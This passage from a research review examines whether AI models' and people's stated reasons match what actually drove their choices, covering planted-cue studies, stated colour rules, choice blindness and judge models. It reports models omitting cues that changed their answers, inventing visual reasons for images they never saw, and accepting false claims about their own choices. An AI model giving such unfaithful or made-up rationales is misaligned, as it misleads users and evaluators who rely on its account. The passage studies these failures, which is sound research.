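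A rationale for a similarity judgment has to state how the pictures are alike or different. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 3,000 spot-the-difference pairs. Each change altered an object's colour, moved it or removed it. There was one change in 2,000 of the pairs and two to five in the rest.

For pairs with one difference, each model was asked whether the pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. Some models answered yes to both. GPT-4o contradicted itself in this way on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones, and Claude 4.5 Haiku on 16.5% and 37.5%. Some smaller models contradicted themselves less on the hard pairs, but only because they missed the difference and consistently called the pictures the same.

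For pairs with several differences, the researchers first asked the model how many there were, then stated its answer as fact and asked it to find them. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated only 58.3% of the differences described by GLM-4.5V, the best of the 12 models, as real. The figure was 40.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 39.3% for GPT-4o itself. This method pushes a model that counted too many differences to invent some, so models' unprompted descriptions may be more accurate.

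Lv and colleagues call such descriptions unfaithful, meaning that they are false of the picture. Studies of planted cues use the word differently. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether descriptions are true of the picture, by checking each step of a chain of thought against the image, and it reports correct answers that followed false descriptions. A false description of the picture can still be a true account of the choice. If a model misperceives a purple shape as red, describes it as red and answers "red" for that reason, it has described the cause of its answer correctly. In the example of the framed crate, by contrast, the rationale was true of the picture but left out what had moved the answer.

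### Did the model notice the cue?

One objection to all the planted-cue studies is that a model can't report a cue it hasn't detected. A mark in a picture might change the model's calculations without the model recognizing it as a suggestion. The rationale would still be incomplete, but because of a failure in perception rather than reporting.

A model might not mention a cue because it failed to perceive it. This explanation is fairly weak for text hints. A hint that names an option is in plain language, and models often refer to such hints, so they can evidently recognise them. The explanation is much stronger for marks in a picture. Rahimiakbar and colleagues accept that their counts can't separate cues a model failed to perceive from cues it perceived but did not report.

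The researchers also examined three of the models internally with a method called Patchscopes. They took the numbers a model had computed just before answering a question with a marked picture, inserted them into a text-only prompt and measured how probable the suggested wrong answer became. For Qwen2.5-VL, marking the picture raised that probability from 20.7% to 46.5% in 13 cases where the model had followed the marks without mentioning them. In the four cases where it had acknowledged them, the probability rose from 9.0% to 73.5%. The preference for the wrong answer was therefore present in the model's internal numbers even when its rationale omitted the marks. However, a preference for an answer such as "red" does not show that the model had also recorded that something pointed to it, and the researchers say the test does not establish awareness of the cue.

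Some models mention a feature without giving it as a reason. In Balasubramanian and colleagues' study, many of the models' rationales about hair colour mentioned the person's gender, but almost none gave it as a reason for the answer. Failure to notice gender can't explain that omission, although how much gender influenced the answers remains uncertain. Lv and colleagues describe a comparison of two meals in which the model's attention fell on the food that differed, yet it wrote that the pictures were identical. This example is only suggestive, because attention shows which part of a picture the model drew on but not what it recognised there.

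A direct test would be to show the model the same marked picture and ask whether anything in it points to one of the options. If Qwen2.5-VL could identify the marks in most of the 40 scenes where it had followed them without mentioning them, it probably didn't leave them out because it failed to notice them. If it couldn't, better instructions to disclose the marks would help little, because the model would first have to learn to recognise them.

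## Do models follow the rules they state, and do people?

Researchers can plant cues to find causes that an explanation leaves out. They can also ask for a rule and check whether the choices follow it. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked people and vision-language models what share of an object must be a given colour for it to count as that colour, and also had both name the colours of partly coloured drawings.

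The drawings were black-and-white outlines of 220 objects and 25 geometric shapes. Software filled in between 0% and 100% of each drawing, in 13 steps. The objects appeared in a typical colour, such as red for an ant, and an untypical one, such as blue for a strawberry. There is no correct answer to whether an apple that is 40% red counts as red, so the only test of an answer is whether it follows the observer's own rule. If the rule sets the threshold at X%, the faithful answer is the colour for drawings that are at least X% coloured and "white" for the rest.

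The models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. Each answered in four set-ups: rule and colour in a single reply, rule first with the picture in view, rule first without the picture, and colour first. The 173 people each labelled 90 drawings by clicking "white", the colour used, or a colour that wasn't there. They set their rule on a slider, some before labelling the drawings and others after.

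### How often the models broke their rules

When more than 55% of a drawing was coloured, people and models nearly always named the colour. Below that, their answers differed. When 20% of an object was in its typical colour, all five models named the colour for most objects, while people answered "white" about 70% of the time. When the drawing had no colour, people and Claude Opus 4.6 never named one, but every other model did in 15% to 25% of trials.

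The models did not invent colours for shapes, so they must have relied on their expectations about the object, which Nemitz and colleagues call a world-knowledge prior. The buttons may explain part of the difference between models and people, because a person who sees a button marked "white" knows that white is an acceptable answer, although Opus 4.6 succeeded without that hint.

According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a typical colour. That figure probably describes the worst level of colouring rather than the average, because in the results section GPT-5-mini's faithfulness fell to about 40% at its lowest. Claude Haiku 4.5's also fell to about 40%, and Qwen3.5-9B's approached 20%. An appendix gives average errors, which measure how far a model's answers departed from what its rule required. The answers are grouped by how far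 the coloured share was above or below the threshold in the rule. An error of 25% means that about one answer in four broke the rule, if every distance from the threshold counts equally.

| Model | Error, typical colour | Error, untypical colour | Error, shapes | Estimates of the coloured share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 16% | 15% | too high |
| GPT-5-mini | 25% | 17% | 12% | close |
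| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 8% | 6% | close |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 22% | 15% | too high |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33% | 31% | 23% | too high |

Every model followed its rules least often on objects in their typical colour. The objects contained more black and grey lines than the shapes did, so the researchers compared pictures matched for this. The models still followed their rules less often on typically coloured objects than on shapes, by 5 percentage points for Opus 4.6 and by 25 to 32 points for the others. People showed no clear difference.

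The results for untypical colours are harder to explain, because expecting strawberries to be red gives a model no reason to call a mostly white strawberry blue. Nemitz and colleagues argue that recognising the object is enough to disturb the colour judgment. The models may instead have treated the white areas as blank paper and named the only added colour. White is a more natural colour for a pentagon than for a strawberry, which would explain why the models did this less with shapes.

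The models' stated rules also changed from picture to picture. When Qwen3.5-9B could see the drawing, its stated threshold tended to rise with the amount of colour, from an average across set-ups of 30% for uncoloured objects to over 60% for fully coloured ones. GPT-5's rose by only about three percentage points over the same range. This drift makes the models look more faithful than they would with a fixed rule, because the threshold is lower for drawings with little colour.

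Even Opus 4.6, the most faithful of the five models, gave very different rules for the same apple, which was 10% red. In two set-ups it stated a threshold of 30% and called the apple red, although in one of them it had just described the apple as mostly white. When it stated its rule before seeing the apple, it gave a threshold of 65% and answered "white". When it had to name the colour first, it said "white" and then gave a threshold of 75%, which it called an industry standard.

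### Do people follow theirs?

People also broke their stated rules, although Nemitz and colleagues conclude that people, unlike the models, are faithful to them. When asked for their threshold first, people gave an average of 60% but switched from "white" to the colour at about 33%. When asked last, they gave an average of 52% and switched at about 26%. Someone whose threshold is 60% breaks their rule by calling a half-red apple red. At the levels of colouring where agreement was lowest, people's answers matched their stated rules only about 30% of the time, which is below the lowest rates given for GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

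The conclusion that people are faithful depends on a second score, which replaces each stated threshold with one estimated from people's actual choices. This score stayed above 80%, but it measures whether people are consistent, not whether they do what they say. A person who states a threshold of 90% and always switches at 30% would get a perfect score. Nemitz and colleagues judge the models by their stated thresholds, so they hold people and models to different standards.

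They explain the gap by saying that people overestimate how much of a drawing is coloured. On this account, someone with a 60% rule calls an apple red at 33% because 33% looks like 60%. Chan and Wang (2004), whom they cite, found that people overestimate coverage, but only by 10% to 20%. Even if those are percentage points, 33% would look like 43% to 53%, still short of 60%. The experiment didn't ask people to estimate coverage, so it can't show how large their error was.

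The models had to estimate coverage, and three of the five (GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B) overestimated it. That could also explain some of the cases where those three broke their rules, but not the cases where GPT-5-mini did, because its estimates were close.

Nemitz and colleagues also point out that people's rules and behaviour changed together. Those who stated their rule first gave a threshold eight points higher than the others, and their switching point was about seven points higher. Having to state a rule apparently made people stricter. But these are group averages, and a better test would check whether individuals with higher thresholds also switched later. Stated thresholds varied widely between people (the standard deviation was more than 20 points), so the data would suit such a test.

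The test was harder for people in one respect, because each person gave a single rule for all 90 drawings, while a model gave a new rule for each drawing, usually with the drawing in view. People may also have had ordinary objects in mind when they set the slider, and then treated the white areas of a line drawing as not yet coloured in. That would produce a gap even if they estimated coverage correctly.

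The better-supported difference between people and models is that the models' answers, and how well they followed their rules, depended on what the drawing showed. People applied much the same threshold to a red ant, a blue strawberry and a yellow pentagon.

### Reasons that sound right

Psychologists have long doubted people's accounts of their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

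In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, the brand Tide) from 10% to 20%. Almost none of them gave the word pairs as a reason, although nearly all could remember them. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

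Some of these explanations may have been true. If 10% of students would have said "Tide" without the word pairs, then about half of those who said "Tide" with the word pairs would have said it anyway. For those students, a mother's choice of detergent may have been the real reason. The experiment shows that some students left out a cause of their answer, but not which ones.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible, rather than by recalling how they made it. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. In one experiment they describe, students read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's filthy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional effect, yet 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the effect. Students who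 hadn't read it predicted much the same, so having read the passage didn't make the readers' reports any more accurate.

Balasubramanian and colleagues have a very similar idea, that models mention a cue when it seems reasonable to rely on it. In both cases, position has an effect but goes unmentioned.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their studies. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the error rates are a poor guide to how often everyday explanations are wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A person may also be right that something other than the planted cause mattered more.

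*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that the stocking experiment is the wrong test of introspection, because the researchers asked people what caused their decision, whereas introspection gives access to the process of deciding. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't cover rationales, because a person who says "I picked the bucket because it is metallic" is making a claim about a cause.

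### Defending a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons, which the stocking experiment couldn't do. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

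People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) immediately. Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the total was at most 26%. People noticed somewhat more often when they had unlimited time, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

Some people justified the swapped photograph by a feature that only that face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so that feature can't have been the reason for their choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, so some trace of the real choice remained. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between the reasons given for swapped and unswapped photographs. Confidence and detail are therefore poor evidence that a person's stated reason is the real one.

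*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006), a reply to critics, presents the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. But the swap creates a situation that hardly ever occurs naturally, so people who invent a reason for a choice they never made may still explain their real choices correctly.

A more serious objection is that people may notice the swap and not say so. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions of the experiment with eight swaps per person, and afterwards asked participants to identify the swapped pictures.

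| Pictures | People | Swaps reported at once | Unreported swaps identified later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour photographs | 41 | 56% | 83% |
| Black-and-white faces | 23 | 60% | 29% |

With the colour photographs, participants had noticed most of the swaps they seemed to miss but hadn't reported them. Ten participants never reported a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps they hadn't reported.

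The case is weaker for faces, which the original experiment used. People later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, although they may have noticed more and forgotten them, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Their pupils widened at those swaps too, but that doesn't prove they knew what had happened. People also suspect a computer error more easily than a card trick, so the results may not apply fully to the 2005 experiment.

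Grassi and colleagues conclude that people know more about their choices than choice blindness suggests, but their results don't show that the spoken reasons are any more faithful. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. If they knew it was the wrong picture, they were going along with the experimenter, and their explanations would still have misled a reader.

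### Telling a model it chose the other one

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested people and language models for choice blindness, using pairs of written answers instead of pictures. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot replies and then had to justify their choice, but the page sometimes showed the reply they had rejected. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps.

For the models, Wu left the conversation unchanged and told them they had made a choice they hadn't, for example by saying "Great, so you preferred Response A". Nine of the fifteen models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

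This doesn't show that models know their own choices better than people do, because only the models could reread their earlier answers. Wu therefore ran a version in which the model's first answer contained only a label, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false choice 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, although the paper's abstract presents DeepSeek-R1's jump as the general result. Six models detected the false attribution almost perfectly with or without the reasons.

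When Wu correctly named the models' choice but openly pressed them to change it, the typical model did so 91% of the time. Many of these models had just corrected a false claim about their choice, so they could tell what they had chosen. Like Grassi and colleagues' silent participants, they went along with the experimenter anyway.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a related test of where a model's reasons come from. The researchers randomly sampled one option from a model, then put it into the conversation as the model's choice. The model's later explanations supported whichever option was sampled, even though chance had decided it. When the conversation already contained a secret choice and a reason for it, the model repeated that reason.

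None of these tests on models used pictures, but a visual version would be simple to run. An experimenter could have a vision-language model pick the odd one out of three photographs, then ask why it picked one of the others. The model could still check its earlier answer, so the experimenter would have to edit that answer in the conversation to match the photograph named in the question.

### Reporting what mattered

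People do much better when they know which properties to report on. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine listed attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. The participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from each person's choices and correlated them with the weights that person had stated. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films.

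About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which made their task easy. Without such people, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy judged that person's weights less accurately than the person did. This is evidence against the idea that people only make plausible guesses about themselves.

These results don't contradict Nisbett and Wilson, who expected accurate reports when the real causes are obvious and plausible, as they are when the nine attributes are listed. *People confabulate with high confidence* suggests another way the two sides could be reconciled, which is that people invent reasons mainly when the internal evidence behind a choice is weak. Grassi and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since participants reported swaps more often when they had been confident of their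 choice.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, applied a similar test to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with one important addition. They first gave the models preferences that nobody could guess. For each of 100 invented shoppers, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100. The shopper picks the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

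Here x₁ to x₅ are the option's values on the five attributes, and w₁ to w₅ are the weights. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 60 and floor area a weight of −30, and two flats are equal on the other attributes. The first flat has values of 1.0 for ceiling height and 0.5 for floor area, so it scores 60 − 15 = 45. The second has values of 0.2 and 0, so it scores 12, and Macbeth chooses the first.

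The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per shopper without showing them the weights. They then used new choices to estimate the weights the models were using, and separately asked the models to state them. The stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the same models got 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own answers, because they made choices and reported weights in separate conversations.

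Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for 100 new shoppers whose preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is less conclusive, because a model can partly guess what a shopper would want in a breakfast cereal, and training may have taught it to express such guesses better.

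Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models' scores with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people. The figures are similar but measure different things. The human figure averages separate correlations, each over one person's nine attributes, while the models' figures pool 500 attributes from 100 kinds of choice. People also reported on choices they had just made, whereas the models had no record of theirs.

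The experiment shows that a model can hold usable information about what drives its choices, but not how the model accesses it. Plunkett and colleagues accept that training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe themselves correctly without introspection. The models' reports concern general tendencies, so a model that correctly says it values high ceilings could still give a false reason for choosing a particular flat.

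No one appears to have repeated this experiment with pictures. Researchers could train a vision-language model to pick the odd one out using randomly weighted properties, such as colour, material and position in the row, and then ask it how much weight it gives each property. The question would name every property, so if the model reported all the weights except the one for position, the reason could not be that it didn't know position might matter.

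A list of named properties would still leave out whatever people see but can't easily put into words. *Probing semantic and visual representations in material perception* (Liao, Sawayama and Xiao, 2024) measured how much that might be. Sixteen people arranged 72 computer-generated pictures of soaps, rocks, squishy toys and blends of these, placing similar materials close together. They also described each picture's material, colour, optical properties, mechanical properties and surface texture. A language model turned the descriptions into lists of numbers, which the researchers used to calculate how similar the descriptions were.

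Each person's descriptions matched their own arrangement only weakly or moderately, with correlations from 0.10 to 0.52. When descriptions and arrangements were averaged over the group, the correlation was 0.74, so much of the individual mismatch was probably noise, some of it from converting short texts into numbers. But the group's descriptions still did not match its arrangement picture by picture, mostly because people used similar words for different samples of the same material.

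Liao and colleagues predicted every participant's arrangement better when they combined that person's descriptions with information from an image network. People evidently compared the materials partly by visual details that their descriptions left out. The descriptions weren't reasons for particular choices, so the study doesn't measure faithfulness directly. But someone who honestly says that two soaps go together because both are translucent may be leaving out the details that led them to group the soaps.

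## How do rationales mislead evaluators, and what helps?

A false or incomplete rationale does harm only when someone relies on it. A user may accept a wrong answer because the rationale sounds right. An examiner may give full credit for a right answer even though the model misread the picture. A researcher may treat the rationale as a record of what the model compared. An automated judge may prefer an answer for its detail rather than its accuracy.

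### Wrong answers that sound right

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured this effect with text alone. They split 80 online workers into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge whether each of 20 hard-to-check claims was true. Half the claims were false. One group saw only the claims, another also saw passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw an explanation from GPT-3.5 that included its verdict.

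| What people saw | Accuracy, all claims | When GPT-3.5 was right | When GPT-3.5 was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

GPT-3.5 judged 78% of the claims correctly. Its explanations helped people about as much as the passages did, and in less than half the time. But when it was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the reasons, because no group saw the verdict without them.

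Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, did separate the two, using questions about pictures. All 160 participants saw the picture, the question and the system's answer, but only half also saw its explanation. For half the items, the researchers had secretly given the system a greyscale copy of the picture. They chose only questions that the system answered correctly from the colour picture and wrongly from the greyscale copy.

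The researchers had disabled the systems' ability to recognise colours. On a five-point scale, people who saw only the wrong answers rated this ability at 1.7 on average, while people who also saw the explanations rated it at 2.2. The explanations also raised the ratings for shapes, materials and overall competence. All of these ratings stayed low, since people could see from the picture that the answer was wrong.

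A user who can't see the picture has no such protection. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation, which blind people face when they ask a model about a photograph. Participants read a question, the answer from LLaVA-1.5 7B (a small model from 2023) and its explanation, then marked the answer as right, wrong or "unsure". Half of the 100 answers were wrong. The 30 people who saw no other information accepted 61% of the wrong answers and rejected 14% of the right ones.

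In a follow-up experiment, people judged each answer on its own before they saw the explanation. Seven groups did this with questions about everyday photographs. Reading the explanations made them much more willing to give a verdict, which they did 29% of the time before and 76% after, across all seven groups. Their verdicts were hardly more accurate, at 59% right before and 61% after.

### Right answers that hide a misreading

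The best-known evidence comes from medicine and is now of historical interest. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model, on picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4V had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason to an answer, and physicians checked each part. Jin and colleagues report that it chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians. But 35.5% of its right answers came with a flawed rationale, most often because of errors in the image description (27.2%).

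In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis without recognising that the two skin lesions pictured came from the same disease. The rest of the evidence may have been enough to support the diagnosis, so an error like this doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4V guessed. The physicians didn't grade one another's rationales, so there is no human error rate to compare with GPT-4V's.

Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, tested later models on 94 questions from the 2025 exam. Two radiologists rated how well each response described the images, from 1 to 5, and the researchers examined every response that averaged 2.5 or less. They did not report how many of these poor descriptions came with right answers. GPT-5.1, for example, gave 34 poor descriptions but only 19 wrong answers, so at least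 15 of the poor descriptions came with right answers.

| Model | Right answers | Poor descriptions | Right answers with a poor description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 70 | 35 | at least 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 83 | 13 | at least 2 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 75 | 34 | at least 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 75 | 27 | at least 8 |

For GPT-5.1, that is at least one right answer in five, and for Gemini 3 Pro, it is at most 13 in 83, or 16%. These rates are not directly comparable with GPT-4V's, because Jin and colleagues counted any flaw, while Miki and colleagues counted only descriptions that the radiologists rated as poor.

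The models could often find the right answer without reading the images. GPT-5.1 got 73 of the 94 questions right with no images and 69 when given images from other questions. On one question, all four models correctly identified an ovarian cyst as endometriotic, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the suspicious nodule inside it, and GPT-5.1 put the cyst on the wrong side of the body.

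An exam can even give the less coherent response a higher score. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, describe two small models that both called the same mammogram normal. MedGemma assigned it the category for a normal scan, which was wrong. InternVL3 contradicted its own description by assigning the correct category, which means the patient needs further imaging.

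The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 150 visual puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. The model solved 41% of them, but it misread the figures in 29% of those it solved.

### Rationales as evidence of what a model saw

A rationale can mislead a researcher by mentioning properties the system could not see. When Sieker and colleagues asked what season a greyscale picture showed, one system answered "fall" because "the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had received no colour information, so it must have guessed the green from the context. A researcher who counted the properties in such rationales would wrongly conclude that the system had compared colours.

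More recent models do this too. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reports that several models described detailed heart-trace findings when the image was blank. Some also gave the same answer for two different images and described each image in a way that supported that answer. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) gives examples in which GPT-5 answered without an image and then made up a visual reason when asked to explain. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

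None of these experiments involved similarity judgments, but evaluators could easily make the same mistake when studying them. If people and a model both said "because it is red" for 40% of their odd-one-out choices, they might not share a strategy, because the model might only have learned how people explain such choices. The systems that Sieker and colleagues tested had learned directly from human explanations. Evaluators can tell whether colour mattered only from the choices themselves, for example by changing the colours and checking whether the choices change.

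### Judges that reward detail

Developers often use one model to grade another because people can't read thousands of answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gave such judges a picture, a question and two answers, and compared the answers they chose with the ones people preferred. Removing the picture lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people only from 66.5% to 65.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 66.9% to 64.9%.

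To find out what the judges relied on instead, the researchers had GPT-4o mark which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the picture. They then calculated:

informativeness bias = agreement when people preferred the more informative answer − agreement when people preferred the less informative answer

The bias was 59 points for GPT-4o and 41 for Gemini. People preferred the less informative answer in 32% of the pairs. Based on these figures, GPT-4o agreed with people about 85% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only about 26% of the time when they preferred the less informative one.

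In one example, a judge model compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One answer was that the name wasn't visible, and the other was an invented name, supposedly carved on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although when asked the question directly, it had correctly answered that the name wasn't visible.

Longer answers tend to be more informative, but length accounts for only part of the bias. GPT-4o's bias was still 45 points when the two answers were equally long. Mistakes by the human annotators could account for some of the rest. If the more informative answer is usually better, mistakes will be unusually common among the pairs where annotators preferred the less informative one, so even a good judge will appear to do badly on those pairs. The park example shows that at least some of the bias is real.

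Rationales can also influence a model that checks facts. *Med-StepBench* (2026) asked models to find false statements about medical images. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88% of them without a rationale, 96% with a rationale written by a language model and 70% with one written by a clinician. The paper suggests that fluent clinical language makes false statements more persuasive. But in all three conditions, about half of the statements Gemini flagged were true. It was a poor checker even without a rationale, and the clinicians' rationales seem to have made it flag fewer statements, both true and false.

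Simpler automatic scores can miss the problem. Sieker and colleagues tried BERTScore, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a human-written one. Explanations generated from colour and greyscale pictures got almost the same scores (0.76 and 0.74 for one system), although people rated the two sets of responses very differently.

### Scoring the explanation

He and colleagues propose two scores that compare an explanation with the picture and with the other possible answers. For visual fidelity, a language model turns each visual detail in the explanation into a yes-or-no question, and a vision-language model answers the questions by looking at the picture:

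visual fidelity = questions answered "yes" / all questions

For contrastiveness, a program hides the answer options wherever they appear in the explanation. Another model then estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each option:

contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all the options

In one example, a model answers "noon" for a photograph taken in the afternoon, and its explanation mentions a clock and the shadows. Half of the visual details in the explanation are accurate, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation supports noon at 0.98, afternoon at 0.72 and morning at 0.01, so contrastiveness is 0.98 / 1.71 = 0.57. This score is low because the explanation omits the time on the clock, which would have ruled out noon.

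The table shows how the scores affected people's judgments of the 100 answers about everyday photographs. Accuracy leaves out the "unsure" responses.

| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A random number | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
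| Both scores | 66.4% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
| The two scores multiplied | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

Multiplying the scores worked best, raising people's accuracy by 11 points and lowering their acceptance of wrong answers by 15. But a random number lowered that acceptance by 10 points, so much of the drop may have come from people becoming more cautious when they saw any score. The random number also made them reject more right answers, so their accuracy barely changed. The real score reduced both kinds of error, so it did help people tell right answers from wrong ones, though they still accepted almost half of the wrong answers.

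People seem to have treated the score as a general estimate of whether the answer was right, since accuracy was still about 68% when the multiplied score was labeled "visual fidelity" or "contrastiveness". Users who need only such an estimate may be able to use one that takes less computation. On the everyday photographs, the probability LLaVA assigned to its own answer separated right from wrong answers nearly as well as the multiplied score did. On harder questions from university subjects, that probability was almost useless, and the multiplied score was somewhat better.

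Both scores measure only the text, and neither shows what caused the answer. In the example of the steel bucket, crate and barrel, a model that picked the bucket for its grey colour but wrote "because it is metallic" would score well on both, since the bucket is the only metal object.

Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (*ExCritique*, 2026) add a third score for what an explanation leaves out. Their method lists the visual concepts relevant to the question and calculates the share that the explanation mentions. They built all three scores into a visual tool and tested it with 16 AI researchers and practitioners, who found more possible problems using it than using a spreadsheet-style display. The third score would be hard to use for similarity judgments, because there is no agreed list of the aspects that matter when comparing images.

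### Other remedies

Showing people both sides of an argument can reduce misplaced trust. Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 argue both for and against each claim. People who saw both arguments relied less on wrong explanations, but overall they did no better than people who read Wikipedia passages. Adding an ordinary explanation to the passages did not improve results.

Explaining the model's uncertainty has been less successful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that such explanations, which were expected to help people decide when to agree with an AI system, did not differ from ordinary ones in the expected ways. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory and confusing. Asking a model to disclose what influenced it is also unreliable, because disclosure and errors can increase together.

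Zou and colleagues suggest that automated judges first correct both answers against the picture, keeping as much detail as possible, and then compare the original answers with the corrected text. This reduced informativeness bias by up to 17% and improved performance by up to 9.8%. GPT-4o's initial bias was so large that most of it would remain even after the largest reduction.

### A procedure for similarity studies

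The safest approach is to treat a rationale as a hypothesis about why the model made its choice, and then test it. Researchers have tried most of the necessary steps separately, but no published study appears to have combined them for image similarity.

| Step | What researchers have tested | What is inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record choices with and without a request for reasons | The effect on classifying pictures and answering questions about them | The effect on similarity choices |
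| Show the pictures in every order | The effect of order on similarity choices | |
| Edit the property that the rationale names | The effect on questions about photographs | The effect on similarity choices |
| Edit a property that the rationale leaves out | The effect of planted cues | The effect of an object's own properties |
| Ask people for reasons under the same prompt | People's stated colour rules and descriptions of materials | A direct comparison of reasons for the same choices |
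| Report changes in choice beside the rationale | Errors and acknowledgments for planted cues | The same comparison for edited properties |

Researchers should ask the model for its reasons in a separate conversation, so that the request can't affect the choices recorded without it. They should also keep any reasoning the model writes before it answers, because that reasoning can affect how well the model uses the picture. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* reports that Qwen2.5-VL 7B became worse at judging statements about an image as its reasoning went on, until it was close to guessing.

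All six possible orders of a triplet are worth testing, even when the model seems accurate. Nam and colleagues found that shuffling the answer options changed most models' answers, although they added options at the same time, which may have contributed. Testing three versions of a triplet (the original and one for each edit) in all six orders, with and without a request for reasons, takes 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 questions. Asking each question twice shows how often answers change by chance and brings the total to 72, or 7,200 for 100 triplets.

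The two edits should change properties that could each explain the choice. For the steel bucket, if the rationale names the metal, the obvious property to edit alongside it is the grey colour. Results from 24 questions per version might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Bucket picked | Rationale named the material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 |
| Original, repeated | 21 of 24 | 20 of 21 |
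| Wooden but still grey | 20 of 24 | 2 of 20 |
| Brown but still steel | 7 of 24 | 7 of 7 |

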